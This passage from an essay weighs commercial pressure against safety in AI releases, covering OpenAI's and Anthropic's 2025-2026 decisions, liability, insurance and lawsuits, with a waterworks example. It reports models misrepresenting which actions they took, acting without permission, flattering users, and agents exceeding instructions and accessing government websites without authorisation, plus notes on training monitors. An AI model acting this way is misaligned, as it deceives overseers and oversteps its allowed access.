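This case is strong evidence of commercial pressure, because it involves a rival, a warning and an internal message about speed. But the known harm was slight. Microsoft had admitted users from a waiting list, and it dealt with the worst of the behaviour within ten days. The executive was largely right that the company could fix the chatbot later.

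In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and one said testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

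Both accounts may be accurate, since a computer can finish in an hour what once took a person a week. But automation mostly speeds up tests somebody has already designed, and does less to replace the weeks in which a tester discovers by chance an ability nobody thought to look for.

OpenAI also updated GPT-4o that month, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's own account, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its measurements and trial users' reactions were good. OpenAI does not mention competitors in this account. The company seems to have relied on the wrong measure rather than rushed, though an outsider could mistake one for the other.

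Two developers have revised their written safety rules to account for competition. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and stayed stricter than the rival. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead.

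The events of 2026 are harder to interpret. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra, and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

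The launch came at most five weeks after the first public warning. That could have been enough time if the safeguards were nearly finished and worked well, but far too little if they weren't, and the dates alone don't show which was the case.

The evidence that some precautions came late is better. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face. The new system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Commercial pressure might well lead a company to put off such an expense, but so might underestimating the danger.

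### Held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

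Both faults would matter at a waterworks, where an engineer may have only the agent's report to show which valve it closed.

The cancellation is good evidence against the claim that competition always wins, because OpenAI gave up a more capable product weeks before its launch. But OpenAI lost less than the cancellation suggests, since customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If such a short delay gave a rival only a 5 per cent chance of getting there first, the right-hand side of the formula would fall from 300 to 50, and even a developer that bore only 500 of the loss would wait (75 against 50). Zeff calls the decision a rare case, so it is little evidence of what a developer would do if repairs took a year.

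Pausing training is a more expensive form of restraint because it can delay every later model. In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. In September, it again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that training was to resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards.

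OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays" to its research but doesn't give a figure. It also had other reasons to slow down. Former researchers had issued widely read warnings, and some employees had resigned. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra had also left the company so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company with such a shortage may lose less by pausing its training, since it may be able to use some of the same computers for paying customers.

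Governments can change a release date too. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer. The release date is therefore an imperfect measure of OpenAI's caution, because it partly reflects the government's.

Permanent rules would be stronger evidence of restraint than a single cancelled model. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company now trains models without an internet connection, and that its monitoring automatically stops the training if a model gets online anyway. The real test of these rules would come if OpenAI's model had just failed a check and a rival were about to launch a better one.

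Anthropic has restricted access to some models instead of delaying every release. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, and gave it to selected companies so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. By November it was selling one underlying model in two forms, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

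Restricting access lowers the risk immediately without giving a rival three months to catch up, although the developer loses some sales. This makes it the easiest form of caution for a company facing competition to adopt. It works best against misuse, because the developer can check who is applying. It protects less against the model's own mistakes, which an approved power company would encounter like any other user.

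### Agreeing on a limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up. The two wrote that OpenAI's September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they reasoned that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, but that if several follow the same rules, each knows what its rivals have to do.

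An agreement of this kind lowers *q* in the formula. Even without a lawsuit or a change in the law, the developer that bears only 500 of the loss will wait as long as the chance of a rival releasing first is below 7.5 per cent, because 0.075 × 1,000 is 75.

The developer also has to believe that its rivals will keep the agreement. Suppose a rival that secretly broke it would still have a 30 per cent chance of releasing first. The developer would then wait only if it put the chance of cheating below 25 per cent. Companies that are behind also have more to gain from cheating than the leader does, so it may be hard to persuade them to accept a limit that suits today's leader.

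To know when a model has reached a limit, developers need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. OpenAI usually reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, measured on its own unpublished program code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, those are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

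Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's answer on 4 December, along with the company's own figures. Each developer measures the loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company can't be compared with 0.8 at another. Kaplan also objects that the measure covers only the first stage of training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of their later training. If developers capped only the first stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

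This is a serious objection to using perplexity as the only measure, but not to setting shared limits. OpenAI itself proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Kaplan raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of the OpenAI essays names anyone who would check the results. Without such checks, each developer would have to trust its competitors' figures.

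Even a perfect measure of this kind would track capability, not reliability, so a waterworks couldn't use it to judge whether a model was ready to set pump speeds. An agreement could still help by giving developers time to finish reliability tests.

OpenAI also wants governments involved. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules in the United States and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The rules would apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes combining collective action by developers with government measures that change their incentives. Government involvement may also be necessary because rivals who agree among themselves to hold back a product can breach competition law.

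### Why buyers hurry too

A waterworks has no rival that can take away its customers, so its *q* is close to zero. According to the formula, it should wait whenever further testing would reduce its own losses. But waiting also postpones the savings that the waterworks bought the model for.

Suppose a pump agent would save the waterworks $10,000 a month. A six-month trial in read-only mode would cost $60,000 in lost savings, but it would reduce the chance of a burst main in the agent's first year of control from 3 to 1 per cent. A burst would do $4 million of damage, of which the waterworks would pay only $1 million. Flooded households and closed shops would bear the rest. The trial is therefore worth 0.02 × $1 million, or $20,000, to the waterworks, which skips it because it costs more than that, even though it is worth $80,000 to the town as a whole.

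A company may hardly notice that it is adopting an AI assistant, because software suppliers add assistants to programs that offices already use. A manager then has to decide to keep the assistant out instead of deciding to buy it. Staff shortages also push companies to adopt AI, as does its use by attackers.

Pendleton and colleagues attribute the speed of adoption partly to hundreds of billions of dollars of expected private investment, concentrated in a few companies, and to a widespread wish to secure American dominance in AI. They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, because AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. The growth of AI therefore adds to the pressure on grid companies to use it, since a company with a long queue of data centres waiting for a connection has an obvious reason to buy software sold as a way to speed up its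 studies.

Pendleton and colleagues are fairly optimistic that demand for AI is strong enough to cover the cost of making it more resilient, if operators act soon. That seems plausible for a large electricity company, which can insist on a fallback system and still save money. A small waterworks has less bargaining power, and its supplier may offer every customer the same contract.

### Who pays for a failure

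Standard contracts leave most of the loss with the customer. OpenAI's business terms have capped its liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a waterworks that pays $24,000 a year and suffers $1 million of damage could recover at most 2.4 per cent of its loss. In its terms for individuals, OpenAI has told users not to rely on the output as a sole source of truth. Microsoft's 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot described it as being for "entertainment purposes only".

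Ordinary software has come with similar clauses for decades, so they aren't an admission that a product is bad. But they keep *L* small for the developer, and the formula favours an early release when *L* is small. A developer that advertises a model for industrial work but declines to guarantee any of its answers is asking the buyer to trust the model more than the developer does.

A utility can try to negotiate a higher liability cap for faults that the supplier knew about, or payment when accuracy falls below an agreed level. If no supplier will accept such a clause at any price, that is some evidence that the suppliers don't fully trust their own figures.

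Contracts bind only the people who sign them, so a household with a flooded cellar can still sue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline had to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told people. A company that buys a model and loses such cases has a reason to demand better models. In the European Union, a revised directive on product liability covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Injured people can claim without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

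Insurers are taking steps to exclude some AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company but not with 10,000 losses at once from the same AI agent's mistake. If 50 waterworks all used one model, a single mistake could likewise affect all of them at once.

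An insurance exclusion raises *L* for a buyer who would otherwise have been covered, so it should make that buyer more careful. It is a poor deterrent for a company with few assets. A start-up with $100 million in assets can't pay more than that for a $3,000 million disaster, so its side of the formula is only 0.15 × $100 million, or $15 million, and it will release its model almost regardless of the risk. Its customers and their neighbours would bear the rest of the loss uninsured.

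Insurance that depends on measured performance might do more good. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that underperform. The policy might pay, for example, if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Because the insurer's own money is at stake, it has to find out how reliable the tool was to begin with, and it can charge more for one that nobody has tested properly.

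On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

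OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, which makes OpenAI look less unusual. But we would also expect such incidents if competition pushed all these companies to take the same risk.

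California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, far too little to affect a decision worth hundreds of millions. A court might count many more violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants binding orders to end the practices. These demands could matter more than the penalties. An order that made the company meet certain conditions before each test would apply no matter how small its share of the damage was.

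The allegations remain unproven, and they concern how OpenAI tested its models, not when it sold them. In June, Florida had made the broader accusation that the company knowingly put profits above users' safety to win an AI "arms race", according to Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). Either case could produce internal documents that show how OpenAI weighed speed against safety.

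### Telling pressure from judgement

Without such documents, outsiders see little more than the launch date and whatever the company chooses to publish. A developer will release its model if it expects another three months of testing to achieve almost nothing, but also if it expects the testing to achieve a lot and would bear little of the loss from skipping it. In either case it will announce that the model is ready, and may believe it, so outsiders can't infer its reason from the announcement.

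A decision to delay a release can also have more than one motive. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might reward fast growth, but they might also punish a scandal, so a delay before the sale could come from concern about safety, the share price or both. A customer may not care about the motive as long as the model improves, but it matters for predicting what the company will do next time, when a delay may cost more.

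Some internal records would help to distinguish the two:

| Record | Suggests pressure | Suggests honest judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Managers lowered the pass marks after seeing the results | The pass marks stayed the same |
| Launch calendar | The date moved forward after a rival's announcement, and testing shrank to fit | The date followed the end of testing |
| Safety staff's advice | Leaders overruled it without answering the objections | Leaders followed it, or gave a technical reason for not doing so |
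| Version history | The tests covered an earlier version of the model | The tests covered the version on sale |
| List of known faults | Serious faults were still open at launch | Only minor ones were |

OpenAI should already have many of these records. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Records of rejected recommendations would be the most revealing. A binding agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in 2025 also requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

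OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it. The company would like these documents to become safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. It concedes that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Even a weak safety case would help answer this section's question if it had a reliable date, because outsiders could see whether the company wrote the argument before or after it made the decision.

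A single release will seldom show whether commercial pressure decided its timing, but a series of releases might. Suppose a developer tested most of its models for about eight weeks but tested four for only three weeks, each time just after a rival's launch. That pattern would be hard to explain by engineering alone. An investigator would still have to check whether the four were minor updates that needed less testing, and would need the test dates, which companies rarely publish.

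Buyers could keep similar records of their own decisions. Before its trial, the waterworks could write down how many bad proposals it would tolerate, who may stop the project, and when it has to decide. The date on the purchase contract is also worth checking. If the waterworks signed a three-year contract in March and the trial ended in June, the trial's results did not influence the purchase.
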